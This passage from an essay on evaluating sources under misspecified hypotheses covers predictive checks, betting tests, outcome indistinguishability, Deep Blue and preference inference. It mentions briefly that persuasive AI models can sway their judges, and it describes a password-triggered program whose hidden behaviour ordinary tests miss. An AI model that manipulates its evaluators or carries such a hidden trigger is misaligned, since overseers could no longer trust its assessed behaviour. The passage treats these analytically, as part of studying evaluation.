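A *posterior predictive check* makes the missing comparison. Gelman, Meng and Stern worked the method out in 1996, and *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes it as still the most widely used way to assess a Bayesian model. It works like this:

1. Compute the posterior from the data.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. Repeat this many times.
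3. Choose a *test quantity*, a number that summarises some aspect of the data, and calculate it for the real data and for each simulation.
4. Count how often the simulated value is at least as extreme as the real one. This proportion is the posterior predictive p-value.

In the coin example the posterior is almost entirely on 0.75, so the evaluator simulates tosses at that rate. Only about 7 in 10,000 simulations produce 60 heads or fewer, which is a strong sign that something is wrong.

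Whether a model passes a check can depend on the test quantity. In 1882 Simon Newcomb timed light over 7,442 metres, and two of his 66 measurements were far below the rest. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, discuss a textbook analysis that fits a normal distribution to these data. The model clearly fails when the test quantity is the smallest measurement. When the test quantity is a measure of asymmetry in the middle of the data, the p-value is 0.208 and the textbook reports no misfit.

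Hjort and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing what values to expect from a correct model. The check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, which pulls the p-values towards one half. An evaluator that allowed every heads rate from 0 to 1 would have this problem if it tested the total number of heads. It would fit the rate to the observed total, so its simulations would reproduce that total, whatever it was. Hjort and colleagues cite a case in which the p-value was 0.409 although the data conflicted seriously with the model. They recommend simulating many data sets from the prior and the model, calculating the p-value for each, and finding how many are as low as the p-value from the real data.

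A simpler method is to fit the model to one part of the data and check it against the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that this gives valid p-values under standard conditions. But it leaves less data for fitting, and *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) points out that this may make misspecification harder to detect.

### Is checking a kind of updating?

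Gelman and Shalizi call this "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". An evaluator can use the check to reject a model even when it has no alternative, whereas updating can only move probability among the hypotheses it already has. Gelman and Shalizi compare such checking to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury showed that Newtonian theory had serious problems before relativity and quantum mechanics existed.

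They also give an example from their own work on American elections. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted model showed that it didn't, so they let the effect vary, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. A failed check is often less helpful than these graphs were, and *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that it may give the analyst little guidance on how to build a better model.

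Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are necessary but distrusts the p-values. He generated 50 data points from a curve with heavy-tailed noise, then fitted a straight line with normal noise. The curvature was easy to see on a graph, but a test quantity that compared the two end points with two middle points gave a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line by the usual standard. When he added a curvature term to the model and updated, the posterior for its coefficient was clearly above zero. He then studied the outliers until he found an odd pattern, and built a test quantity around it that gave a p-value of 0.032 against the model that had generated the data. Kruschke concludes that an evaluator that notices a misfit should write down a larger model that includes it, and assess that model with Bayes' rule. He suggests that even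 noticing the misfit might be Bayesian, if the brain holds a library of possible patterns and a prior over them.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, concede that they have no full account of how to check models. They wonder how an artificial intelligence could check its models without a "homunculus" to compare the data with the predictions, and they allow that Kruschke may be right that this comparison could itself be Bayesian. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a position in between. They keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method and use model checks to decide when to trust its results.

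Kruschke is right about test quantities chosen after the fact. But his remedy requires a better model, and an evaluator facing a source it cannot represent may not have one. The library of patterns doesn't help either, because it is another hypothesis class and may not contain the true pattern.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Betting deals with Kruschke's objection by making the evaluator commit to each bet before it sees the outcome. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats a hypothesis as an offer to sell bets at the prices the hypothesis implies. The evaluator starts with $1, buys a bet on the next observation, and stakes its winnings on the one after that, never risking more than it has. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the evaluator shouldn't expect to get rich. Getting rich is therefore evidence against the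 hypothesis, and the factor by which the evaluator has multiplied its initial stake measures the strength of that evidence.

Any such bet amounts to a rival set of probabilities. If the bettor gives the actual outcome a probability q and the hypothesis gives it p, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/p. Suppose the bettor spreads its stake evenly over all heads rates from 0 to 1. It first gives heads a probability of one half, so against the 0.75 hypothesis it has two thirds of its stake after heads and twice its stake after tails. The bet is fair if the hypothesis is true, since the expected multiplier is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. After that, the bettor's probabilities follow Laplace's rule of succession.

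After 60 heads in 100 tosses, this bettor has multiplied its stake about 27 times against the 0.75 hypothesis. A bettor that had known the true rate would have multiplied it 224 times, so the cost of not knowing is a factor of about eight. *Ville's inequality*, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, gives these numbers a meaning:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the hypothesis is true.

To see why, suppose a bettor stops as soon as it has $20. No strategy can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so its expected wealth is at most $1. Since its wealth is never negative, the chance that it ends with $20 can't exceed 1 in 20. A factor of 27 is therefore enough to reject the 0.75 hypothesis with an error rate of 5%. A separate stake against the 0.25 hypothesis would have grown about 95 billion times. Since the bettor can reject every member of the class, it can reject the whole class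 at the same error rate.

The word "ever" means that the evaluator can look at the results after every toss and stop when it likes. If it did this with a conventional 5% test, it would eventually reject a true hypothesis. The bets don't have to follow a plan either. *The Language of Betting* imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day on a whim what to forecast, the rainfall one day and the temperature the next. A sceptic can still bet against him daily, as long as she places each bet before the weather arrives. If she turns $1 into $1,000 in a year or two, she has a convincing case against him.

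The factor of 27 is also a Bayes factor. If the Bayesian had included the even spread of heads rates in its class, its odds against 0.75 would have changed by that factor. The bettor, however, doesn't need to believe this alternative or assign it a prior. The bettor's rival probabilities may also be false, but they have to predict better than the hypothesis.

### Patterns that the bettor did not think of

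Suppose a source repeats heads, heads, heads, tails forever. Exactly 75% of its outputs are heads, so any check on the total number of heads will support the 0.75 hypothesis. The bettor that spread its stake over all heads rates will have lost about 89% of it after 100 tosses. But the hypothesis is badly wrong because it treats the tosses as independent, when each one is predictable.

A bettor that suspects this pattern and stakes everything on it multiplies its money by about 90 in eight tosses. It does even better against every other fixed heads rate, so it can reject all of them together. But it would lose everything the first time the pattern failed. It is safer to divide the stake among several strategies, as *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes for evaluating AI models. With only 1% of the stake on this pattern, the bettor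 would have multiplied its total by at least 80 after 16 tosses.

A bettor can also learn what to bet on. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a method for monitoring a prediction model in use, in which the bettor keeps a histogram of past p-values and bets that future ones will follow the same distribution. According to the paper, the histogram picks up a weaker and weaker signal after a change, because the p-values drift back towards the distribution they would have if nothing were wrong.

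No computable betting strategy can detect every computable pattern. Every fair bet has at least one outcome on which the bettor makes no profit, and a source that can work out the bets can always choose that outcome. This is Putnam's construction again, with a bettor in place of the predictor. (Forecasters who know the test and try to pass it raise a similar problem, which belongs with the evaluation of track records.)

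### Sources that pass every efficient test

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Much of modern cryptography assumes that such generators exist, although nobody has proved it.

Suppose a source uses a 256-bit seed to produce a million bits, and the evaluator believes the source is a fair coin. Given unlimited time, the evaluator could run the generator on all 2^256 seeds and find the one that produces this output. A fair coin would almost certainly produce a string that matches no seed. The fair-coin hypothesis is about as far from the truth as it could be, with a KL divergence of nearly one bit per toss. But no bettor with realistic computing power has an appreciably better chance of getting rich against this source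 than against a real coin. If one did, its strategy would be an efficient test for telling the source from a coin.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, extend this idea from coin tosses to predictions about individuals. Their example is a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. A *predictor* gives each individual i a probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A test A looks at an individual and an outcome, which is either the real one, o*, or one drawn at random using the predictor's probability, õ. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a set of tests if, for every test in the set,

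|P(A(i, o*) = 1) − P(A(i, õ) = 1)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, no test in the set behaves noticeably differently on real outcomes and invented ones.

If every patient's fate is already fixed, and no efficient test can tell in advance which half will survive, then a predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance is wrong about every patient. It is still outcome indistinguishable for all efficient tests. Dwork and colleagues prove that an outcome indistinguishable predictor exists for any source. Its size depends on the tests and on ε, but not on how complicated the source is. So an evaluator can have a fairly simple hypothesis that is false and still passes every test the evaluator can run.

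The result depends on how much access the tests have to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the program, and define four levels of access:

- The board sees only patients and outcomes.
- It also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients.
- It can ask the program about any patient, including invented ones.
- It can read the code.

At the first two levels, the size of the predictor need only grow in proportion to the size of the tests, for a given ε. At the third level, for some sources no efficient predictor passes every efficient test, provided that PSPACE contains problems that randomised algorithms cannot solve in polynomial time. The board can check outcomes on harder questions against the program's answers to easier ones. In Hex, for example, a player has a forced win if some move leads to a position from which the opponent has none,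 so reliable answers about the positions one move later are enough to check the present one. The proof itself uses a different PSPACE problem, because it must also work when some answers are wrong. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should at least be able to query it.

### Does an undetectable error matter?

For many decisions, finding out that every hypothesis is false doesn't matter. Suppose the evaluator has an efficient rule for choosing actions and can efficiently calculate the payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the individual and the outcome. It can turn this calculation into a test that outputs 1 with probability equal to the payoff, so the overall probability of a 1 is the expected payoff. If the predictor passes this test, the payoff the evaluator expects based on the predictor is within ε of the true average. In the example of the patients,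 an evaluator that learned that each patient's fate was fixed could not make better decisions unless it could also work out who would survive.

This argument fails when the stakes are large compared with ε. If payoffs range up to a million, an error of ε in probability can cause an error of a million times ε in the expected payoff. The source described earlier gives wrong answers on the 1% of questions on which it profits, yet with ε at 0.01, the hypothesis that it is always right passes every possible test.

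New information may also let the evaluator detect the error. Dwork and colleagues observe that a person's genome identifies them almost uniquely but doesn't determine whether they can repay a loan. A predictor based on genomes might pass every test until someone adds bank records to the data. The evaluator can then revise the predictor until it passes the new tests, and Dwork and colleagues show that such additions can require only a limited number of substantial revisions.

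Finally, someone else may be able to exploit what the evaluator cannot detect. An evaluator that offers even odds on the bits of a pseudorandom source will lose every bet to a person who knows the seed. But the evaluator should soon become suspicious, because that person's bets are new data. A program that behaves normally unless its input contains a secret password is more dangerous, because ordinary tests would almost never include the password and the evaluator might see no sign of trouble until someone used it.

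### A class can fail a test but never prove itself

An evaluator can show, with a known risk of error, that every hypothesis in its class is false, but it can never show that the class contains the truth. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions up to today and different ones from tomorrow. Both give the data so far the same probability, so no test of those data can distinguish between them.

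Estimates can also be brittle when an evaluator gets many features of the truth exactly right. Owhadi and colleagues extend their brittleness result to an evaluator that has specified its prior beliefs about the averages of a quantity between 0 and 1, its square, its cube, and so on up to some high power. Many complete priors fit these beliefs. With precise enough data, the evaluator's estimate of the quantity's average can fall anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on which of these priors it uses, however high the power.

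Tijmstra (2018), in *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice*, accepts that passing a test gives an assumption some support, but argues that we can't tell from the result how much support it gives, or how plausible the assumption now is. Gelman and Shalizi borrow an answer from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who judges a test by its *severity*. Roughly, a pass is good evidence that a particular error is absent if the test would probably have caught that error had it been present.

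The betting test on the coin is not very severe after 100 tosses. If the true rate is 60%, the bettor that spread its stake evenly will have at least 20 times its original stake at that point in only about 54% of runs, so a pass would be weak evidence against that rate. After 1,000 tosses the bettor would almost certainly have reached the threshold, so a pass would rule out 60% fairly convincingly. A pass would still be no evidence against a source that repeats heads, heads, heads, tails.

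## What a surprising output says about its source

When a source fails an evaluator's tests, the evaluator learns that its hypotheses are wrong, but not whether the source is any good. Suppose a chess program plays a move that its opponent had given a 1% chance. The move may be a mistake or a random choice. It may also be better than any move the opponent considered, or serve some aim other than winning. The opponent usually can't tell which from the move alone.

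### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a person playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, she assigns a probability to every legal move. She then plays RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random using the probabilities she would have given for Deep Blue in that position. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue. For example, if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and she can't tell which are more likely, she gives each one 5%. RandomBlue then chooses among them with equal probability, and a beginner could beat it.

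A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not have this combination of beliefs. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it, and Deep Blue's chance of winning is the sum of these products over all the games it wins. Forecasts of the moves in every position would therefore determine the forecast of the result, which would be the same for both programs. A human player cannot compute that sum because there are far too many games. Instead of deriving her forecast of the result from her beliefs about moves, she bases it on other evidence, such as Deep Blue's record and her knowledge that its programmers built it to search for winning moves. Her beliefs about moves and her beliefs about results are strictly inconsistent, but each set may be the best she can manage.

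*Vingean uncertainty* is being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what the result will be. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a story about a character with superhuman intelligence.

Suppose the opponent makes a move that the player gave a 1% probability. If the opponent is RandomBlue, this is good news for her, because she had reasons to think the move was bad and it was picked at random. If the opponent is Deep Blue, it is bad news, because Deep Blue's search rated the move above all the others, including the ones she thought were strong. Perhaps the others were worse than she thought, but for such an unlikely move to beat every one of them, it is probably much better than it looked. She should expect the rest of the game to go worse for her than she did before.

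If she doesn't know which program she is facing, the move doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, because it had a 1% chance under each.

A surprising output is evidence of hidden merit only if its source is better at the task than the evaluator. An adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, so a surprising move is either a mistake or a sign that the opponent isn't trying to win.

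Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict them could also make them, and would then be as smart as the system. The proof doesn't rule out predicting the outcome, or making statistical predictions of the decisions that do better than chance. Yampolskiy also suggests estimating the amount of surprise from the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the source. But the difference in intelligence can't be inferred from the amount of surprise. In one example, a chess player forecasts Deep Blue's moves, and a program called RandomBlue picks moves at random using the probabilities she assigned. If her forecasts are well calibrated, RandomBlue's moves will surprise her as much, on average, as Deep Blue's do.

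### How a shallow evaluator mistakes skill for noise

The *noisy-rationality* model is a standard way to infer what an agent wants, or how competent it is, from its choices. It assumes that better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of option a, and β measures how reliably the agent picks valuable options. When β is 0, the agent is equally likely to pick any option. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best one.

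The model requires values for Q, and an evaluator often has only its own. Suppose a weak chess player watches a much stronger one. In each position she finds two reasonable moves and scores her favourite one point above the other. According to the model, the odds that the strong player will choose her favourite are e^β to 1. If he chooses it three times out of four, the best estimate of β is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If he chooses it only half the time, because he often sees something she has missed, the best estimate is 0, and the model describes him as choosing at random.

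Watching more moves doesn't help her work out whether he chooses at random or is a far better player whose reasons she can't see. As far as she can tell, each of the two moves has a 50% chance under either hypothesis, so even a thousand moves would leave her odds between the hypotheses unchanged.

An evaluator can use a player's results to distinguish skill from random choice. Suppose a player who chose at random between the evaluator's two candidate moves would win 10% of games against a regular opponent, and a much stronger player would win 90%. Each win then multiplies the odds in favour of skill by nine, and each loss divides them by nine. If the player wins nine games out of ten, the odds increase by a factor of 9^8, or about 43 million. Even if the evaluator initially thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the player was strong, she should now think it about 98% likely.

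She could find the 10% figure without understanding anything about the strong player, by tossing a coin to choose between her candidate moves and counting how many games she wins. In the terms of the previous section, this is a predictive check with the result of the game as the test quantity. The hypothesis that the source is skilled fits into her hypothesis class because it predicts only how often the source wins, not which moves it will make.

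This works only if the evaluator can assess the results. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate. But the effects of dietary advice may take decades to appear, and an economic policy can't be compared with what would have happened without it. The source must also be unable to change how the results look. This condition can fail when the result is the evaluator's own opinion, as in experiments where persuasive AI models sway their judges.

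Results are also stronger evidence of skill when skill makes a large difference to them. Suppose a lucky guesser beats the stock market in half of all months, and a skilled investor in 55%. A good month then multiplies the odds that an investor is skilled by 1.1, and a bad one by 0.9. If the investor is skilled, it would take about 3,500 months, or nearly three centuries, to gather as much evidence as the ten games of chess provided.

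### A weak engine ranks the champions

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, put an evaluator in roughly this position. They used Crafty, a chess program rated lower than many of the world champions, to rank fourteen champions by the quality of their moves. They took more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches, starting at the twelfth move of each game. Crafty searched each position to a depth of 12 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Each move's score was the difference, in pawns, between Crafty's evaluation of that move and its evaluation of the move it rated highest. Guid and Bratko left out positions that Crafty evaluated as already decided, because a player who is clearly winning may sensibly prefer a safe move to the strongest one.

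José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest average loss, at 0.10 pawns per move. Vladimir Kramnik came a close second, and Garry Kasparov was fourth with 0.13. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, was last with 0.23. Capablanca also had the simplest positions, as measured by how much Crafty's choice of move changed as it searched deeper. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

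In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) objected that this method measures who plays most like Crafty. If Crafty were used to rank chess programs, it would put itself first and tend to rank stronger programs in reverse order of strength. Riis's best example is a bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001, which Riis considered crushing and possibly the only winning move. Crafty, searching to 12 plies, did not rank it among its twenty best moves and marked it down by more than two pawns.

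Other readers had also complained that Crafty was too weak to judge the champions. Guid and Bratko answered them with a small model, which Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, later developed. Suppose each position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the referee finds it with probability r. When either of them errs, each inferior move is equally likely. The referee gives credit when its own choice matches the player's, which happens with probability

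p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r) / n

With ten inferior moves and a referee that is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are much too low, but their order is correct, and the referee does not favour the player of its own strength. In this model, the order is correct whenever the referee does better than random choice, given enough positions.

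The model assumes that the referee's errors are independent of the players' errors, and Riis essentially objects that they are not. Suppose everyone can see the best move in 80 positions out of 100. In the other 20, the best move is hard to see, and both the referee and an ordinary player prefer the same natural-looking alternative. A great player who finds all 100 best moves scores 80%, while the ordinary player scores 100%. The referee is right 80% of the time, far more often than chance, but still ranks the ordinary player above the great one.

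In their fuller reply, Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger program or a deeper search would be unlikely to reverse the order of champions whose scores clearly differed. When they varied Crafty's search depth from 2 to 12 plies, the scores changed but the order of those champions hardly did. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of depth and sample they tried. However, the data were not enough to separate every champion, as only 52.7% of the pairs differed significantly.

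Stronger programs gave similar results. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2011) repeated the analysis with Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of the time. Capablanca and Kramnik again came first and second, and Steinitz last. Kasparov overtook Karpov, and Bobby Fischer did much better than before. Guid and Bratko infer that a program's style can affect the ranking only to a limited extent.

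This is good evidence that the worst version of Riis's objection is false. If deep moves had dominated the scores, the ranking should have changed a lot as the referee improved. But agreement between chess programs is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges, because programs that search and evaluate in similar ways may miss the same things. Riis would also have expected Fischer's rise, since another of his examples was a winning rook capture by Fischer that Crafty had marked down. *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, by other researchers on chess ratings, calls the idea that Crafty can rank players stronger than itself counterintuitive and in need of justification.

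The best support for the original ranking comes from game outcomes. Guid and Bratko found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the difference in the two players' average losses in each game and the outcome of that game. The player whose moves Crafty rated higher usually won. So a shallow evaluator's scores can be informative on average, even though they may be badly wrong about a single brilliant move. An evaluator can learn how far to trust its scores by checking them against outcomes.

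### When no goal explains the behaviour

A source may also surprise the evaluator because it cares about something the evaluator has not considered. Robots that learn from people often face this problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Each of the robot's hypotheses was a set of weights on a few features of the movement, such as efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot used the noisy-rationality model to infer a person's weights.

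Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. This assumes that people are reasonably good at showing what they want, so the robot has to explain every demonstration by some combination of the features it knows. If the person cares about something else, the robot learns whichever wrong goal fits best. Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer β together with the goal. If no goal makes the demonstration look sensible, the most probable value of β is low for all of them. At β = 0, every goal gives the demonstration the same probability, so the robot's beliefs about the goal don't change. Depending on the task, the robot can then ask for clarification or carry on as before.

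Twelve people guided the robot's arm by hand. When they were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot spread its probability over all the goals at the lowest values of β.

The method failed when the person was in a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some routes that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A goal outside the hypothesis class can go unnoticed if it leads to the same behaviour as a goal inside it. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer hypothesis classes, because such classes can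 explain almost any single demonstration. Only a larger and more varied set of demonstrations would then reveal the problem.

They also tested the method on physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot works out how its known features changed as a result of the push, and what the gentlest push with the same effect would have been. It then estimates

β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

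where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the cost of effort. If the person pushes much harder than the change in known features required, she was probably trying to change something else, and β is low.

Twelve participants corrected the robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature it did not know. In those two, the robot that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the intended movement than one that kept β fixed. There was no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because it had only avoided learning the wrong thing.

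A low β means that the evaluator's values do not explain the choices, but it doesn't show whether the person was careless or had a reason that the robot couldn't represent. The difference hardly matters for the robot, since ignoring the person is reasonable either way and she can always push again. An evaluator that learns from a stronger source needs a different policy. A chess student who ignored every grandmaster move that looked bad to her would ignore the moves she could learn most from.

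### Behaviour does not separate goals from errors

Even a long record may not show whether a source is pursuing an unusual goal or failing at an ordinary one, because random errors average out but repeated mistakes do not. Someone who puts off her tax return every year might be weak-willed, or might not mind the fines. The noisy-rationality model would assign a higher probability to the second explanation, since it treats errors as random and her delays are regular.

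In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a *reward function*, which measures how much it values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and limitations. They prove that even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour.

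That planner seems absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. They show that three degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent values nothing and behaves as it does regardless.
- The agent values doing exactly what it does at each moment, and always succeeds.
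- The agent values doing anything else, and always picks the worst option.

An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, it would have to include that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this greater complexity and state it as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one.

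Another of their results is that we can reverse the correct reward function, have the planner reverse it back before using it, and get the same behaviour from a program that is only slightly longer. In chess, a strong player who wants to win behaves exactly like one who wants to lose but is very bad at it. Nine wins in ten games are equally probable under both descriptions. The factor of 43 million is therefore evidence that the player will keep winning, but it is evidence of skill only if we assume he is trying to win.

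The choice between the descriptions doesn't affect predictions of his next game, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help him or to know what would happen if he became better at getting what he wants. If he wanted to lose, better planning would make him start losing.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. Observers cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. For example, an observer can reasonably assume that someone who enters a chess tournament wants to win. Such assumptions have less basis when the source is unlike a person. Arbital suggests that an evaluator might still recognise skill without knowing its purpose. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting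 cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently. Since that is useful for many purposes, they could infer that an intelligent designer had built the machine.

### Predicting a source in new situations

An evaluator that knows a source's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes generous assumptions: the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, the agent always chooses what it believes to be best, and its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The remaining uncertainty is about the agent's *world model*, its internal picture of what causes what.

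In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. It then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original population, 40% of patients already had that level. Among them, B always gave a good outcome and A did so half the time, so this group contributes 20 percentage points to B's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that level, and the system might believe that all of them would do well on A and badly on B, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 points, and the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

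Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Roughly, the new condition must have been common enough in the data. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of the original patients had already had the new level of blood pressure. Watching the agent in several environments can also narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour it has seen.

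## Reasoning and deciding without a true hypothesis

An evaluator that knows or suspects that all its hypotheses are false must still decide what to do with the next output. Suppose that acting on an output gains 1 if the output is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, and that ignoring it gains and loses nothing. If the output is right with probability p, acting gains p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average, so it is better than ignoring the output only if p is above 80%. Under the evaluator's best hypothesis, p is 85% and acting would gain 0.25 on average, but the evaluator doesn't believe that hypothesis.

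The evaluator could reserve some probability for hypotheses nobody has thought of, or replace the 85% with a range. It could also stop looking for a true hypothesis and try to do nearly as well as the best adviser available. Or it could abstain and leave the decision to someone else.

### A reserve for "none of the above"

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists should reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the explicit hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn this idea into formal rules. Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a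 careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If the inspector started with even odds, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result was very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she begins to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated.

As described earlier, a catch-all gives the evidence no definite probability, which matters a lot here. The inspector's catch-all includes contaminated strips, which always give a positive result, and faulty strips, which never do. If she had reserved 1% for it, its posterior probability could be anything from 0 to 98%.

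Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, and don't give the catch-all a definite prior either. The inspector can still compare her explicit hypotheses with each other, since the evidence favours a careless kitchen over a careful one by 3.2 million to 1 whatever the catch-all's probability. All her other conclusions are conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true. This may not be enough for the evaluator with the 85% estimate to decide. If the catch-all has a probability above about 6%, and the evaluator can't rule out that the output is certain to be wrong when the catch-all is true, it can't tell whether acting is worthwhile.

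### How much credit a new hypothesis deserves

The catch-all becomes more useful when someone proposes a new hypothesis. The inspector can move some of its probability to "the strips were contaminated", as if that hypothesis had been on her list from the start, and then update on the five dishes. If her explicit hypotheses all have equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, without any new evidence. *Logical Induction* (2016), a theory of reasoning with limited computation, lists this use of old evidence among the things a good reasoner should be able to do. Physicists used old evidence when they counted Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for general relativity, although they had known about the orbit long before Einstein proposed the theory.

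Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that an evaluator may never learn the truth if people can keep proposing hypotheses made to fit old data. Suppose a coin is fair and the evaluator already considers that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that this exact sequence was bound to occur and that the next toss has a 90% chance of landing heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the sequence about one chance in a million, while the new hypothesis makes it certain. Even if the new hypothesis starts with a thousandth of the fair coin's prior, it ends up about a thousand times as probable. More tosses would show that it is wrong, but by then someone may have proposed another of the same kind. The evaluator's predictions may never settle at 50%, even if each new hypothesis gets only half the prior of the one before. Each extra toss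 doubles the advantage of a hypothesis that fits perfectly, so the gaps between proposals only need to grow slightly for this to happen.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the evaluator did. If the new hypothesis also draws its prior from a limited reserve, the evaluator's predictions for the next outcome will converge on the right ones once someone proposes the true hypothesis. But old evidence then no longer supports new hypotheses, so the inspector would need five more positive tests before she favoured contamination as strongly.

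Another solution is to give longer hypotheses lower priors, as Solomonoff's predictor does. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) assigns a hypothesis the prior 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. A program that lists 20 random tosses needs about 20 extra bits, which lowers the prior by a factor of about a million and cancels the advantage of fitting perfectly. "The strips were contaminated" stays the same length however many dishes the inspector tests. The treatise argues that this formally solves the problem of new hypotheses, because the class of all programs already contains every reasonable hypothesis. No program can compute K in general, so a bounded evaluator has to estimate it, and its estimate will depend on the language it uses to describe hypotheses. Still, a rough penalty for length seems better than ignoring old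 evidence, since it distinguishes the contaminated strips from the invented coin hypothesis.

### Changing priors after a surprise

Neither approach includes a rule for when to start looking for new hypotheses. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes an agent that follows Bayes' rule as long as it observes events to which it gave a probability above some threshold. When a less likely event happens, the agent turns to its "prior over priors", which gives a probability to each prior on a list of alternatives. It updates these probabilities on the event and adopts the prior that is now most probable.

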